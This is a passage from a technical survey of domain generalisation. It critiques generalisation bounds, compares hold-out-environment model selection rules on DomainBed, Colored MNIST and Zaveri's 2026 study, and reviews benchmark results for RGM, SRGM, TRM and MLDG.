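Suppose tumours make up half the support patches and a fifth of the query patches, with a loss of 0.10 on tumours and 0.05 on normal tissue. If the features of each class are unchanged, the bound is $0.075+0.045=0.12$, and the actual query risk is 0.06. If the features move by an average of 0.2 and $L=1$, the bound rises to 0.32. Calculating the bound requires labelled data from the query environment, and with that data one could measure the risk directly.

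A further theorem is meant to show that the alignment loss in RC-Align controls the Wasserstein term, but it does not show that reducing this loss makes environments more alike. It bounds the Wasserstein term by the sum of the alignment loss, the scatter of the features and the diameter of the feature space. A Wasserstein distance never exceeds the diameter, so the inequality would hold even without the alignment loss term.

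Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, bounds the risk in the target environments by the training loss plus $\beta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2mN)}$, plus a term for the difference between training and target distributions. Here $\beta$ is an upper limit on how much a predictor's average training loss can change when one whole environment is replaced.

The first of these terms is too small. For example, suppose a predictor's loss on every example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it is tested on three environments with 1,000 examples each. Replacing one environment can change the average by a third, so $\beta=1/3$ and the formula gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.0075. But the average falls short of its expected value by more than that about 21 per cent of the time. The proof relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which gives a margin of $\beta\sqrt{N\ln(1/\delta)/2}$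 when each environment counts as one independent unit. For $\beta=1/N$ this is the one-sided Hoeffding margin, which is 0.71 for three environments.

For a loss of at most 1, the term for the shift is $2\sqrt2$ times the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the training and target environments. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions that do not overlap. The term exceeds the maximum loss of 1 once the average distance is above 0.35. Zheng acknowledges that nobody can control the term without access to the target data.

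Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, return to random draws of environments but take the geometry of the feature space into account. Alongside complexity terms and a term for the number of examples, their analysis gives a margin for the number of environments of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{K}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}.$$

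The constant $C$ measures how much environments differ from their average. It is 1 if they are identical, and 5 if there are five equally common environments and an example's environment can be identified from its features. $K$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the feature space, and this curvature must be positive, as on a sphere. With $C=2$ and $K=1$, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is 2.22 for three environments and 0.38 for 100. The margin is smaller than the one from Hoeffding's inequality only if $(C-1)/K$ is below one eighth.

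In the experiments, features on smaller, more strongly curved spheres usually reduced the gap between test error and training error. But this gap can also shrink because training error rises. Shrinking all the features by a factor of ten raises the curvature a hundredfold, and a classifier can compensate with larger weights. High curvature therefore helps only if the classifier does not become more sensitive to its features.

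### Does any bound cover the RGM objective?

Jin and colleagues prove propositions about how RGM relates to IRM, but they do not prove a bound on the risk in a new environment. Bounds that hold for every model in a class, such as Li and colleagues' bound, also hold for a model trained with RGM, but they do not include the regret penalty. We also cannot apply Hoeffding's inequality to the regrets in the penalty, because the representation was trained on every environment. Agarwal and Zhang's guarantee is for a different objective, the largest regret of the whole model.

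A limited guarantee does follow from combining two earlier results. For a given representation $\phi$, let $w$ be the main predictor with the lowest total loss. The section on RGM showed that the regret of $w$ in each training environment is at most the predictive regret $\mathrm{Reg}^e(\phi)$. By the argument about mixtures, its regret in any mixture of the training environments is then at most the largest of these, so

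$$R^P(w\circ\phi)-\min_{w'}R^P(w'\circ\phi)\ \le\ \max_e\mathrm{Reg}^e(\phi).$$

This bound requires exact minimisers, consistent weights for the environments and true risks rather than estimates. It also compares $w$ only with other predictors on the same features, so a representation that discards everything satisfies the bound with zero on both sides if the same constant prediction is best in every training environment. The bound does not cover hospitals that are not mixtures of the training hospitals, and hospitals of that kind are the main reason for using RGM.

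The last table lists the bounds and whether they are informative with three to six environments, as in DomainBed.

| Bound | Main assumption | Quantity bounded | Informative with 3 to 6 environments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent environments; fixed predictor | Average risk | Barely; margin of 0.55 to 0.78 |
| Li and colleagues | Independent environments | Average risk of every model in a class | No; one term alone is above 1.8 |
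| Dwork and colleagues | Some predictor does well in every environment | Share of environments with high error | No, for flexible models |
| Agarwal and Zhang | New data reweight the pooled data | Worst-case regret | Possibly, with many examples and a small $B$ |
| Freni and colleagues | New environment is a mixture of training environments | Worst-case regret | Yes, if regret estimates are accurate |
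| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Strongly convex losses; model updates after each environment | Online regret | Hardly; mainly a result about rates |
| Wang, Wu and Zhang | Worst-case environment distribution; $N\ge V$ | Lowest excess error any method can guarantee | Only in direction; unknown constant |
| Yeom and colleagues | Loss changes gradually with the features | Risk in a held-out environment | Not for an unseen environment; unknown distances |
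| Zheng, with the margin corrected | Fixed predictor; limited effect of replacing one environment | Average risk in target environments | No; margin of 0.50 to 0.71 plus an unknown shift |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | Positively curved feature space; similar environments | Average risk | No, unless $(C-1)/K$ is very small |

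## Does holding out environments choose better models?

With only three to six environments, the bounds are almost uninformative, so we need experiments to find out whether holding out environments helps to choose between models. Choosing only requires scores that rank the candidates correctly, which they still do if every score is 20 points too high. Scores that are right on average can rank candidates badly if they are noisy, so the nearly unbiased estimates that leave-one-environment-out gave for electrocardiograms don't show that it picks good settings.

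### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare the three selection rules from the first section: training-environment validation, leave-one-environment-out (the inner loop) and test-environment selection. They applied each rule to the same 20 random settings. For the final version of the paper, they increased the number of training methods from nine to 14 and trained 58,000 networks. The table gives ERM's average percentage accuracy in the hidden environments.

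| Selection rule | First version: all seven | Colored MNIST | Other six | Final version: all seven | Colored MNIST | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0 | 52.0 | 69.5 | 66.6 | 51.5 | 69.1 |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 68.7 | 63.2 | 36.7 | 67.6 |
| Test-environment selection | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.7 | 68.7 | 57.8 | 70.5 |

Leave-one-environment-out did worst in both versions. Colored MNIST, the dataset of red and green digits, accounts for 79 per cent of the method's gap to training-environment validation in the first version and 62 per cent in the final one. Without that dataset, the gap is 0.8 points in the first version and 1.5 in the final one.

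About 0.6 of those 1.5 points come from a single wildlife camera site in Terra Incognita, one of the seven datasets. The dataset contains photographs from four sites, and at this one ERM's accuracy was 49.8 per cent with training-environment validation and 34.4 per cent with leave-one-environment-out, with standard errors of 4.4 and 5.6 points. But in the final version, all 14 methods did worse with leave-one-environment-out, by 2.1 to 5.0 points. Without Colored MNIST, 13 of the 14 still did worse, and the average deficit was 1.3 points. These 14 results are not independent, because every method was tested on the same hidden environments.

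Test-environment selection shows how much a better selection rule might improve accuracy. For ERM, it was 2.1 points better than training-environment validation in the final version, and nearly all of that gain came from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. On the other five datasets, ERM's accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. The rule does not give a strict upper limit, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied it only to the last saved copy of each network, which ruled out early stopping. On two datasets it did slightly worse than training-environment validation.

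### What goes wrong on Colored MNIST

DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST has three environments, in which a digit's colour matches its label in 90, 80 and 10 per cent of cases.

A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape is right 75 per cent of the time in every environment. Within any single environment, colour predicts the label better than shape does. This holds even in the third environment, where a model that reverses the colour rule is right 90 per cent of the time.

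Suppose the outer loop holds out the 90 per cent environment. Two environments remain, so each model in the inner loop trains on only one. A model trained on the 80 per cent environment learns to follow colour and is only 10 per cent accurate in the third environment. A model trained on the third environment learns the reversed rule and is 20 per cent accurate in the 80 per cent environment. Their average accuracy is 15 per cent, whereas a network that has learned nothing scores 50 per cent. The inner loop therefore selects settings under which the network learns nothing.

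The next table repeats this calculation for each hidden environment and adds ERM's actual accuracy from the final version.

| Share of matching colours in the hidden environment | Inner score of well-trained models | Inner score of an untrained network | Actual accuracy, training-environment validation | Actual accuracy, leave-one-environment-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 50% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
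| 80% | 10% | 50% | 72.9% | 50.1% |
| 10% | 85% | 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

We would expect accuracies of 50.0 and 50.1 per cent from networks that have learned nothing. For ERM on this dataset, the random search varies only the learning rate and the number of examples per training step, so the rule probably chose these networks by stopping training almost immediately.

ERM with ordinary settings would have done well in the first two rows. When the second and third environments are pooled, colour matches the label in 45 per cent of cases, so it is almost useless and the model learns to use shape instead. In the inner loop, a model trained in one environment does fail in the other, but the final model trains on both. When the third environment is hidden, colour predicts the label well in both training environments. Both rules then choose a model that relies on colour, which is right only 10 per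 cent of the time in the hidden environment.

A measure from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, shows how poorly the inner loop matches the outer one. They distinguish diversity shift, in which a new environment has features that the old ones lack, from correlation shift, in which the same features relate differently to the label. For a feature $z$ that takes separate values, all of which occur in both environments, the correlation shift between distributions $p$ and $q$ is

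$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\sum_z\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|.$$

The shift between two environments ranges from 0 to 1. For colour, it is 0.1 between the first and second environments, 0.8 between the first and third, and 0.7 between the second and third. When the third environment is hidden, the inner loop therefore tests a shift of 0.1, but the final model is tested on shifts of 0.7 and 0.8. When the first or second is hidden, the inner loop tests a large shift, but it uses models trained on only one environment, which provides no evidence that colour is unreliable.

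### Why the inner loop can choose badly

If leave-one-environment-out validation does worse than training-environment validation because there are too few environments, the deficit should shrink as datasets have more of them, and in DomainBed it does. The table gives the deficit in percentage points, using the final version.

| Environments in the dataset | Seen by each inner model | Seen by the final model | Deficit, ERM | Deficit, mean of 14 methods |
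|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Colored MNIST) | 1 | 2 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| 4 (four datasets) | 2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 6 (two datasets) | 4 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The pattern is suggestive at best, because the datasets differ in other ways too. One of the two with six environments consists of rotated digits, on which ERM is about 98 per cent accurate with any of the rules, so there is little room for a deficit.

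A small number of environments could cause the deficit in at least three ways. The simplest is that inner models have less training data. With three training environments of equal size, each inner model has a third less data than the final model, so the best learning rate or number of training steps may differ. Training-environment validation holds back only 20 per cent of each environment.

The best settings, such as the strength of a penalty, may also depend on the number of environments, even if the number of examples stays the same. Training the inner models and the final model on the same number of examples could separate the effect of the number of environments from that of the number of examples, but DomainBed did not do this.

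The third possibility is noise from having few folds. Suppose setting X is better than setting Y by 1 point on average over all environments, but its advantage varies between environments with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the advantage is normally distributed, the worse setting will have the higher average over three held-out environments 28 per cent of the time. With ten environments, that falls to 15 per cent. Training-environment validation can use thousands of examples, so its scores are much less noisy, but they measure accuracy in familiar environments. It can still lead to better choices if settings that work well in those environments usually work well elsewhere.

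Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the search for ERM on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using 100 settings instead of 20. The deficit fell from 2.5 points to 0.8. If noise were the main problem, the deficit should have grown, because the highest of 100 noisy scores is inflated more by luck than the highest of 20. This is weak evidence against the noise explanation, since differences of this size on PACS are uncertain.

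### Using a separate environment for validation

One remedy is to set aside one environment for choosing settings and never train on it. The *WILDS* benchmark does this for tissue patches, with three hospitals for training, a fourth for validation and a fifth for testing. Each candidate setting then needs only one training run, and the model scored on the fourth hospital's data can be used without retraining. The disadvantages are that there is one fewer hospital to train on and that the choice depends on a single held-out environment.

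Whether this works depends on how the validation environment differs from the training environments. On Colored MNIST, suppose colour matches the label for 90 per cent of images in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other. A model that uses shape is right 75 per cent of the time. It would score higher than a model that uses colour if colour matched the label for 70 per cent of validation images, but lower if the figure were 85 per cent. The validation environment has to differ enough to reverse the ranking, but it can be less extreme than the deployment environment.

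Selection also helps only if one of the candidates is good. With the third environment hidden, switching from training-environment validation to test-environment selection raised ERM's accuracy only from 10.0 to 28.7 per cent, but raised IRM's from 10.2 to 58.5 per cent. Some of IRM's 20 random settings therefore worked fairly well, but training-environment validation did not select them. The selection rule can thus change a comparison between methods. Averaged over the three environments of Colored MNIST, IRM's lead over ERM was 0.5 points with training-environment validation and 9.9 points with test-environment selection.

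Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention the suggestion of choosing the settings on a different dataset. This uses up none of the available environments, but the two datasets must be similar enough for good settings to carry over.

All these rules choose from a range of settings that a person specified, and that person may have seen test results. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that information can leak into DomainBed this way even if the rule uses only training environments. It also objects that DomainBed lets a method use different settings for each hidden environment, although a deployed model has to work in many. The first objection seems more serious, because a team can legitimately choose new settings whenever its training environments change, but it can't look at the deployment environment before deciding which settings to try.

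### Scoring the worst environment and the gap

All the rules so far average accuracy over environments or examples. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, instead look for the method with the lowest worst-case error over all possible environments. If $W$ is the largest and $B$ the smallest of $N$ held-out error rates, their worst+gap measure is

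$$W+\frac{W-B}{N-2}.$$

A lower score is better, and the measure needs at least three environments. Suppose two methods have these error rates in four held-out environments.

| | Held-out error rates | Average | Worst | Gap | Worst+gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | **0.1875** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Method 2 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.02 | **0.22** |

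Method 1 is better by the average, and method 2 is better by worst+gap. The gap term is included because the worst of four environments is probably not the worst that exists. A large spread among the four suggests that other environments could be much worse.

Hwang and colleagues support the formula with two theorems about a fixed model. The first assumes that error rates in different environments are independent draws from a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$. It states that, with probability at least $1-\delta^2$, the worst error over all environments is $\frac{N+1}{N}W$ to within a margin of order $(b-a)/(N\delta)$. The gap correction that the theorem is supposed to justify is also of order $(b-a)/N$, so the margin is at least as large as the correction. For $N=4$, $b-a=0.20$ and 95 per cent confidence, the margin in the proof is 0.28, while method 1's gap correction is 0.10. The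 stated order of the margin also leaves out a factor that grows when all environments have similar error rates. If the error rate is 0.20 in every environment, the estimate for $N=4$ is 0.25.

A simpler calculation from the same assumption better supports a gap term. The largest of $N$ uniform draws falls short of $b$ by $(b-a)/(N+1)$ on average, and the average gap between the largest and smallest is $(b-a)(N-1)/(N+1)$. Adding $(W-B)/(N-1)$ to $W$ therefore gives $b$ on average. The formula by Hwang and colleagues divides by $N-2$, so its correction is slightly larger.

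Their second theorem states that the true worst error is at most the worst+gap score. But it assumes that the worst and best observed errors each lie within $(b-a)/N$ of the true worst and best. Independent uniform draws don't guarantee this, and with such draws the true worst error exceeds the score with probability $\big(\frac{N-2}{N-1}\big)^{N-1}$, which is 30 per cent for four environments. The score is therefore a reasonable estimate of the worst error, but not a reliable upper limit.

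To test the measure, Hwang and colleagues needed datasets where they could calculate the true worst error, so they extended Colored MNIST to 101 environments, with the share of matching colours running from 0 to 100 per cent. They made between 4 and 24 environments available for training and held each one out in turn. Most of these environments had a strong link between colour and label in one direction, and a minority had one in the other. For each of the 14 DomainBed methods, with default settings, they compared the held-out scores with the true worst error of a model trained on all the available environments.

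Across 12 arrangements of the environments, the rank correlation with the true worst error averaged 0.72 for worst+gap and 0.37 for the average error. Choosing by worst+gap selected the truly best method in 25 of 36 comparisons, while choosing by average error did so in 9. Methods chosen by average error could have a worst-case error around 70 points higher than that of the best method.

The average does so badly here because it can be similar for two models with very different worst errors. Suppose colour gives the right answer in 80 to 90 per cent of cases in five environments and in only 10 per cent in a sixth. A model that always relies on colour has an average error of 27.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent of a model that uses shape. Over all 101 environments, the colour model's worst error is 100 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the shape model.

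The advantage was smaller on more realistic images. Hwang and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to the images in PACS and in VLCS, a collection of photographs from four older datasets, to make 64 environments from each. With four or eight environments available, the correlations averaged 0.71 for worst+gap and 0.64 for the average error. When they left out one of the four original styles of PACS, the average correlations fell to 0.48 and 0.37.

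Success in these results is measured by the worst error, so they do not show that worst+gap chooses better models for a firm that cares about average accuracy. It is also unclear how much the gap term adds. On the extended Colored MNIST, the worst error alone had a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.72 for worst+gap. On a dataset of coloured cats and dogs, the gap alone did best. Worst+gap beat both of its parts only on a third dataset.

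### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most researchers now hold out environments to report results but choose settings by training-environment validation. The method papers *DSP-Reg* (2026) and *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) do this. According to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, most studies in that field do too. Practice varies more when the shift is known to be severe. Ye and colleagues used training-environment validation for PACS and two similar datasets, a separate validation environment for two others, and test-environment selection for Colored MNIST and a dataset of faces.

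*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the alternatives. Its first experiment compared two rules for choosing settings, using PACS and a set of product reviews for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. One rule used training-environment validation, and the other used leave-one-environment-out, weighting the average and lowest held-out accuracies equally. Zaveri searched over 100 settings with each rule and repeated the search ten times.

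The held-out rule lowered accuracy in the hidden environments by 0.12 points on PACS, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 1.03 to a gain of 0.83. On reviews, it lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.05 to a loss of 0.65. It did not clearly help in the worst hidden environment either. It also used three training runs for every setting, compared with one for training-environment validation.

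An inaccurate estimate can still lead to a good choice of settings. On PACS, the settings chosen by training-environment validation scored 94.4 per cent on the validation data and 73.5 per cent in the hidden environments. The estimate was about 21 points too high, but the chosen settings did at least as well in the hidden environments as those chosen by the other rule.

In a second experiment, Zaveri drew 64 settings for each hidden environment in VLCS and Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, and measured each setting's accuracy in that environment. The table gives the rank correlation between each rule's scores and these accuracies. The last column is the average accuracy lost by using the rule's choice instead of the best of the 64 settings.

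| Score used for selection | Correlation, VLCS | Correlation, Office-Home | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 points |
| Held-out average | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.06 points |
| Held-out average minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.16 points |

The best setting beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the hidden environment, so the choice mattered. Training-environment validation already captured much of the possible gain. A score can lead to good choices without ranking all the settings well. In the third row, subtracting the standard deviation from the held-out average lowered the correlation on both datasets but led to better choices.

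Zaveri used these results to design a combined rule. It keeps the 16 settings with the best training-environment validation scores and picks the one whose held-out average minus standard deviation is highest. Zaveri fixed this rule before training any models on two further datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO (synthetic images of the back seats of ten car models). Fixing the rule in advance matters because a rule designed on a benchmark can fit that benchmark by chance.

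The combined rule gained 0.44 points on Terra Incognita and lost 0.25 on SVIRO. Weighting the two datasets equally gives an average gain of 0.10 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.69 to 0.96. The rule did better than training-environment validation in five hidden environments and worse in nine, even though the model it chose had the higher held-out score in all 14. On SVIRO, each inner model trains on eight environments and the final model on nine, so a shortage of environments is unlikely to explain the loss there.

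Chance differences between training runs were larger than these effects. When Zaveri retrained a model, changing only the random seed, the standard deviation of its accuracy was typically 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. Which rule did better depended on the seed in 11 of the 14 hidden environments.

Zaveri concludes that the study shows neither that the held-out rules give a gain nor that they are equivalent to training-environment validation. All the image experiments used the same fairly small pretrained network and only 200 training steps, so longer training or larger models could give different results. None of the six datasets has a deliberately reversed cue like the colours in Colored MNIST, where the selection rule made the largest difference.

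## How do these methods compare with the alternatives on benchmarks?

Choosing settings by performance on held-out environments brought little or no gain over training-environment validation. Holding out environments during training could still help, because it changes what the model learns. RGM and TRM outperformed ERM in their designers' own tests. Other groups have also tested MLDG, and its advantage over ERM disappears on average when both use a large network and careful tuning.

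Besides ERM and IRM, the rivals belong to a few families.

- Feature alignment trains the feature extractor to give features a similar distribution in every environment. CORAL matches their means and covariances, and MMD uses a more general distance between distributions. DANN trains a second network to guess the environment from the features, and trains the extractor to make it fail. CDAN and C-DANN also take the label into account.
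- Loss-equalising methods, such as REx, penalise differences in loss between environments.
- Group-robust training, such as Group DRO, gives more weight to environments with high losses.
- Augmentation adds altered training examples. Mixup blends pairs of examples from different environments, and CrossGrad shifts examples in the direction that most disturbs an environment classifier.
- Weight averaging uses the average of a network's parameters over many points in a training run. Flat-minimum methods look for parameters at which small changes hardly raise the loss. SWAD combines the two.

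### RGM and SRGM on small molecules

In 2020, Jin and colleagues tested both versions of their method on QM9, a collection of 134,000 small molecules with 12 calculated properties. Not counting hydrogen, they trained on about 4,000 molecules with at most seven atoms, validated on 18,000 with eight, and tested on 113,000 with nine. The validation molecules were therefore a separate environment, between the training and test molecules in size. Every method used the same kind of graph network, and the results are averages over five runs.

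The mean of the 12 errors is 41.7 for SRGM and 52.3 for the best alternative, CrossGrad. But this mean combines different units, and over half of it comes from one property, the spatial extent of the electrons (R2). Dividing each error by ERM's error on the same property before averaging gives a better comparison. The last three columns of the table show this comparison, where negative numbers mean a lower error than ERM's.

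| Method | Mean of the 12 errors | All 12 properties | Eight that grow with molecule size | Four that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DANN | 53.6 | −1% | 0% | −2% |
| CDAN | 53.7 | 0% | +1% | 0% |
| IRM | 55.0 | +3% | +2% | +6% |
| MLDG | 57.3 | +5% | +7% | 0% |
| RGM | 48.8 | −8% | −9% | −6% |
| CrossGrad | 52.3 | −2% | −3% | 0% |
| SRGM | **41.7** | **−11%** | **−22%** | +12% |

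SRGM did better than ERM on eight properties, all of which grow with the size of the molecule, such as total energy and heat capacity. It did worse on the dipole moment and three properties of the electrons' energy levels. The published errors for those three have only one or two significant digits, so the 12 per cent is rough. RGM's gain was smaller but more even across properties, and its error was not higher than ERM's on any of them.

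This pattern suggests that much of SRGM's gain comes from handling molecule size better. All the test molecules are larger than the training molecules, so a network that predicts typical values for small molecules will be far off on any property that grows with size. ERM's average error on total energy was about 67 hartrees, the energy unit in QM9. One extra carbon atom changes the total by about 38 hartrees, so the error was equivalent to nearly two carbon atoms. SRGM reduced the error to about 51 hartrees. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each atom would probably do far better than any of these networks.

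The eight successes are also not all separate, because four of the properties are closely related measures of the molecule's energy. QM9 is therefore good evidence that SRGM generalises to larger molecules better than the other training methods for this network, but weaker evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar scaffolds.

Jin and colleagues also varied the severity of the shift by training on molecules with up to eight, seven or six atoms. SRGM had a lower average error than RGM and CrossGrad in all three cases. In the mildest case, the validation molecules had nine atoms, like the test molecules, so the researchers effectively chose settings using the test environment.

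### RGM and SRGM on new scaffolds and proteins

Three medical datasets test generalisation to new scaffolds more directly. They label molecules by toxicity (Tox21), activity against HIV, and whether they pass from the blood into the brain (BBBP). Jin and colleagues sorted the scaffolds by weight, trained on the lightest 80 per cent, validated on the next 10 per cent and tested on the heaviest 10 per cent.

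They also used two protein tasks. In the first, a model must recognise the fold (overall three-dimensional shape) of a protein from an unseen superfamily. In the second, it predicts the stability of proteins that differ by one amino acid from the most stable ones, and is scored by the rank correlation between predictions and measurements. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over five runs. The published table gives these deviations only for molecules.

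| Method | HIV (AUC) | Tox21 (AUC) | BBBP (AUC) | Folds (accuracy) | Stability (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.614 (0.031) | 0.690 (0.008) | 0.895 (0.008) | 20.9% | 0.736 |
| DANN | 0.624 (0.023) | 0.680 (0.005) | 0.896 (0.002) | 22.3% | 0.770 |
| CDAN | 0.613 (0.055) | 0.682 (0.004) | 0.896 (0.005) | 21.9% | 0.750 |
| IRM | 0.637 (0.043) | 0.686 (0.003) | 0.896 (0.009) | 21.0% | 0.723 |
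| MLDG | 0.639 (0.057) | 0.686 (0.009) | 0.896 (0.003) | 22.0% | 0.754 |
| RGM | 0.644 (0.028) | 0.685 (0.004) | 0.895 (0.007) | 23.4% | 0.787 |
| CrossGrad | 0.708 (0.035) | 0.694 (0.006) | 0.902 (0.002) | 20.9% | 0.662 |
| SRGM | **0.735** (0.015) | **0.701** (0.003) | **0.911** (0.003) | **23.8%** | **0.793** |

SRGM came first in every column, but it had more information than most of the other methods. SRGM and CrossGrad used the individual scaffolds or protein families, whereas RGM and the rest used only two coarse environments.

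Most of the improvement on HIV seems to come from the scaffold information, though regret may add a little. CrossGrad, which uses the scaffolds but not regret, gained 0.094 over ERM, more than three quarters of SRGM's gain of 0.121. The difference of 0.027 between the two methods is only about 1.6 times its standard error over the five runs. RGM, which uses regret without the scaffolds, gained 0.030 over ERM, also about 1.6 standard errors.

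On the protein tasks, by contrast, regret looks more useful than scaffold or family information. CrossGrad was no better than ERM on folds and clearly worse on stability, while RGM achieved most of SRGM's gain on both. The encoder was a pretrained transformer, and ERM matched the score that the benchmark's designers had reported for theirs, so the baseline was reasonable.

Some of these differences are small for the size of the test set. The fold recognition test set has only 718 proteins, so SRGM classified about 21 more correctly than ERM and 11 more than DANN. For an accuracy near 22 per cent, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, which is as large as SRGM's lead over DANN. BBBP has 256 test molecules, so the sampling error is at least about 0.02 for an AUC near 0.9, while SRGM's lead over CrossGrad is 0.009. The standard deviations in the table do not include this sampling error, because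 every run used the same test set, though comparing two methods on the same examples removes some of it.

SRGM's margins were larger in the paper's first version. On a COVID dataset, SRGM had an AUC of 0.654, compared with 0.402 for the best baseline. On BACE, another molecular dataset, it had 0.590, compared with 0.530. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so much of the COVID margin was due to the baselines ranking molecules worse than chance. The revised version replaced both datasets.

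### TRM on artificial images

Xu and Jaakkola built datasets in which they could control how reliable each feature was. In 10C-CMNIST, the task is to recognise ten digits, each paired with its own colour. All the images in the first training environment follow this pairing. In the second, between 85 and 95 per cent follow it and the rest have random colours. In the test environment, every colour is random. Test accuracy was 78 per cent for TRM and 57 per cent for both ERM and IRM.

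When the digits' colours carried no information in training and only the background colours changed, every method reached about 98 per cent. ERM scored 98.0 per cent and TRM 98.3, so TRM helps little when no unstable feature is present. If 98 per cent is what a model can achieve without the misleading colours, TRM recovered about half of the 41 points that ERM lost to them.

The result does not carry over to every problem with misleading colours. The labels in 10C-CMNIST are correct, so a model can fit the training data almost perfectly by shape alone. In DomainBed's Colored MNIST, some labels are wrong, which makes colour a better guide than shape within each environment. The first DomainBed study tested nine methods, not including TRM, and all of them scored between 51.5 and 52.0 per cent on that dataset with training-environment validation.

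The second dataset, SceneCOCO, places photographs of objects on background scenes, so that boats, for example, usually appear in front of one particular scene. TRM was the most accurate method at most strengths of this pairing. When the pairing was strongest, MLDG and Fish did about as well as TRM. Fish takes steps through the environments in much the same way as the fast version of sequential MLDG.

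With the pairing removed, ERM scored 64.3 per cent, TRM 65.5 and MLDG 67.4. A model trained on data from the test environment, which serves as an oracle for the whole network, scored 66.9. ERM's regret was therefore only 2.6 points of accuracy.

### TRM on photographs, paintings and sketches

When Xu and Jaakkola compare TRM with IRM, they quote PACS accuracies of 81 per cent for TRM and 74 per cent for ERM. These figures match their results for the held-out paintings, not the average over the four environments. The next table gives the results for each environment separately, with training-environment validation. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are image networks with 18 and 50 layers.

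| Held-out environment | ERM, ResNet-18 | TRM, ResNet-18 | Gain | ERM, ResNet-50 | TRM, ResNet-50 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 73.7 | 80.6 | +6.9 | 83.7 | 85.8 | +2.1 |
| Cartoons | 65.7 | 68.7 | +3.0 | 68.6 | 77.3 | +8.7 |
| Photographs | 94.8 | 93.7 | −1.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 | −0.4 |
| Sketches | 62.5 | 67.1 | +4.6 | 69.8 | 70.9 | +1.1 |
| **Average** | **74.1** | **77.5** | **+3.4** | **80.0** | **82.9** | **+2.9** |

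The average gain was similar for both networks, but it came from different environments. Paintings accounted for half of the gain with the smaller network, and cartoons accounted for three quarters of it with the larger one. A team could not have predicted from the smaller network's results whether TRM would help the larger one with cartoons.

If the published uncertainties are standard deviations and the environments are independent, the average gain over ERM with ResNet-18 has an uncertainty of about 1.3 points. The gain is therefore probably real for this way of training. The lead over MLDG, 1.1 points with ResNet-18 and 0.2 with ResNet-50, is less certain.

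TRM, MLDG and Fish all favour gradients that agree between environments. Such methods appear to help in this training set-up, and much of the benefit may come from this shared property. With ResNet-18, all three averaged at least 76.0 per cent, while ERM, IRM, REx and Group DRO averaged at most 74.9. They were also the top three with ResNet-50 and on Office-Home, where ERM scored 56.8 per cent, Fish 57.6, MLDG 58.2 and TRM 59.7.

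Xu and Jaakkola also tested robustness to groups that are present in training. The task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,700 examples show blond men. The two environments for TRM were men and women. The four combinations of sex and hair colour could not serve as environments, because a predictor trained on just one of them, such as blond men, would have seen only one label.

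| Method | Accuracy in the worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.0% | 94.7% |
| Reweighting | 89.3% | 91.8% |
| Group DRO | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| TRM | 90.3% | 91.6% |

Reweighting makes every group equally common during training. It achieved nearly all of TRM's gain, and the remaining difference of 1.0 point is within reweighting's standard deviation of 1.2. When the weak groups are known and have training examples, there is little reason to use TRM, which is more complicated. However, this test does not measure generalisation to an unseen environment, which is TRM's main purpose.

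### MLDG in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine methods with the same networks, data augmentation and number of random settings. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets in the first version of their study, from 2020.

| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Test-environment selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
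| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| CORAL | **67.2** | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | **64.7** | **69.4** |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

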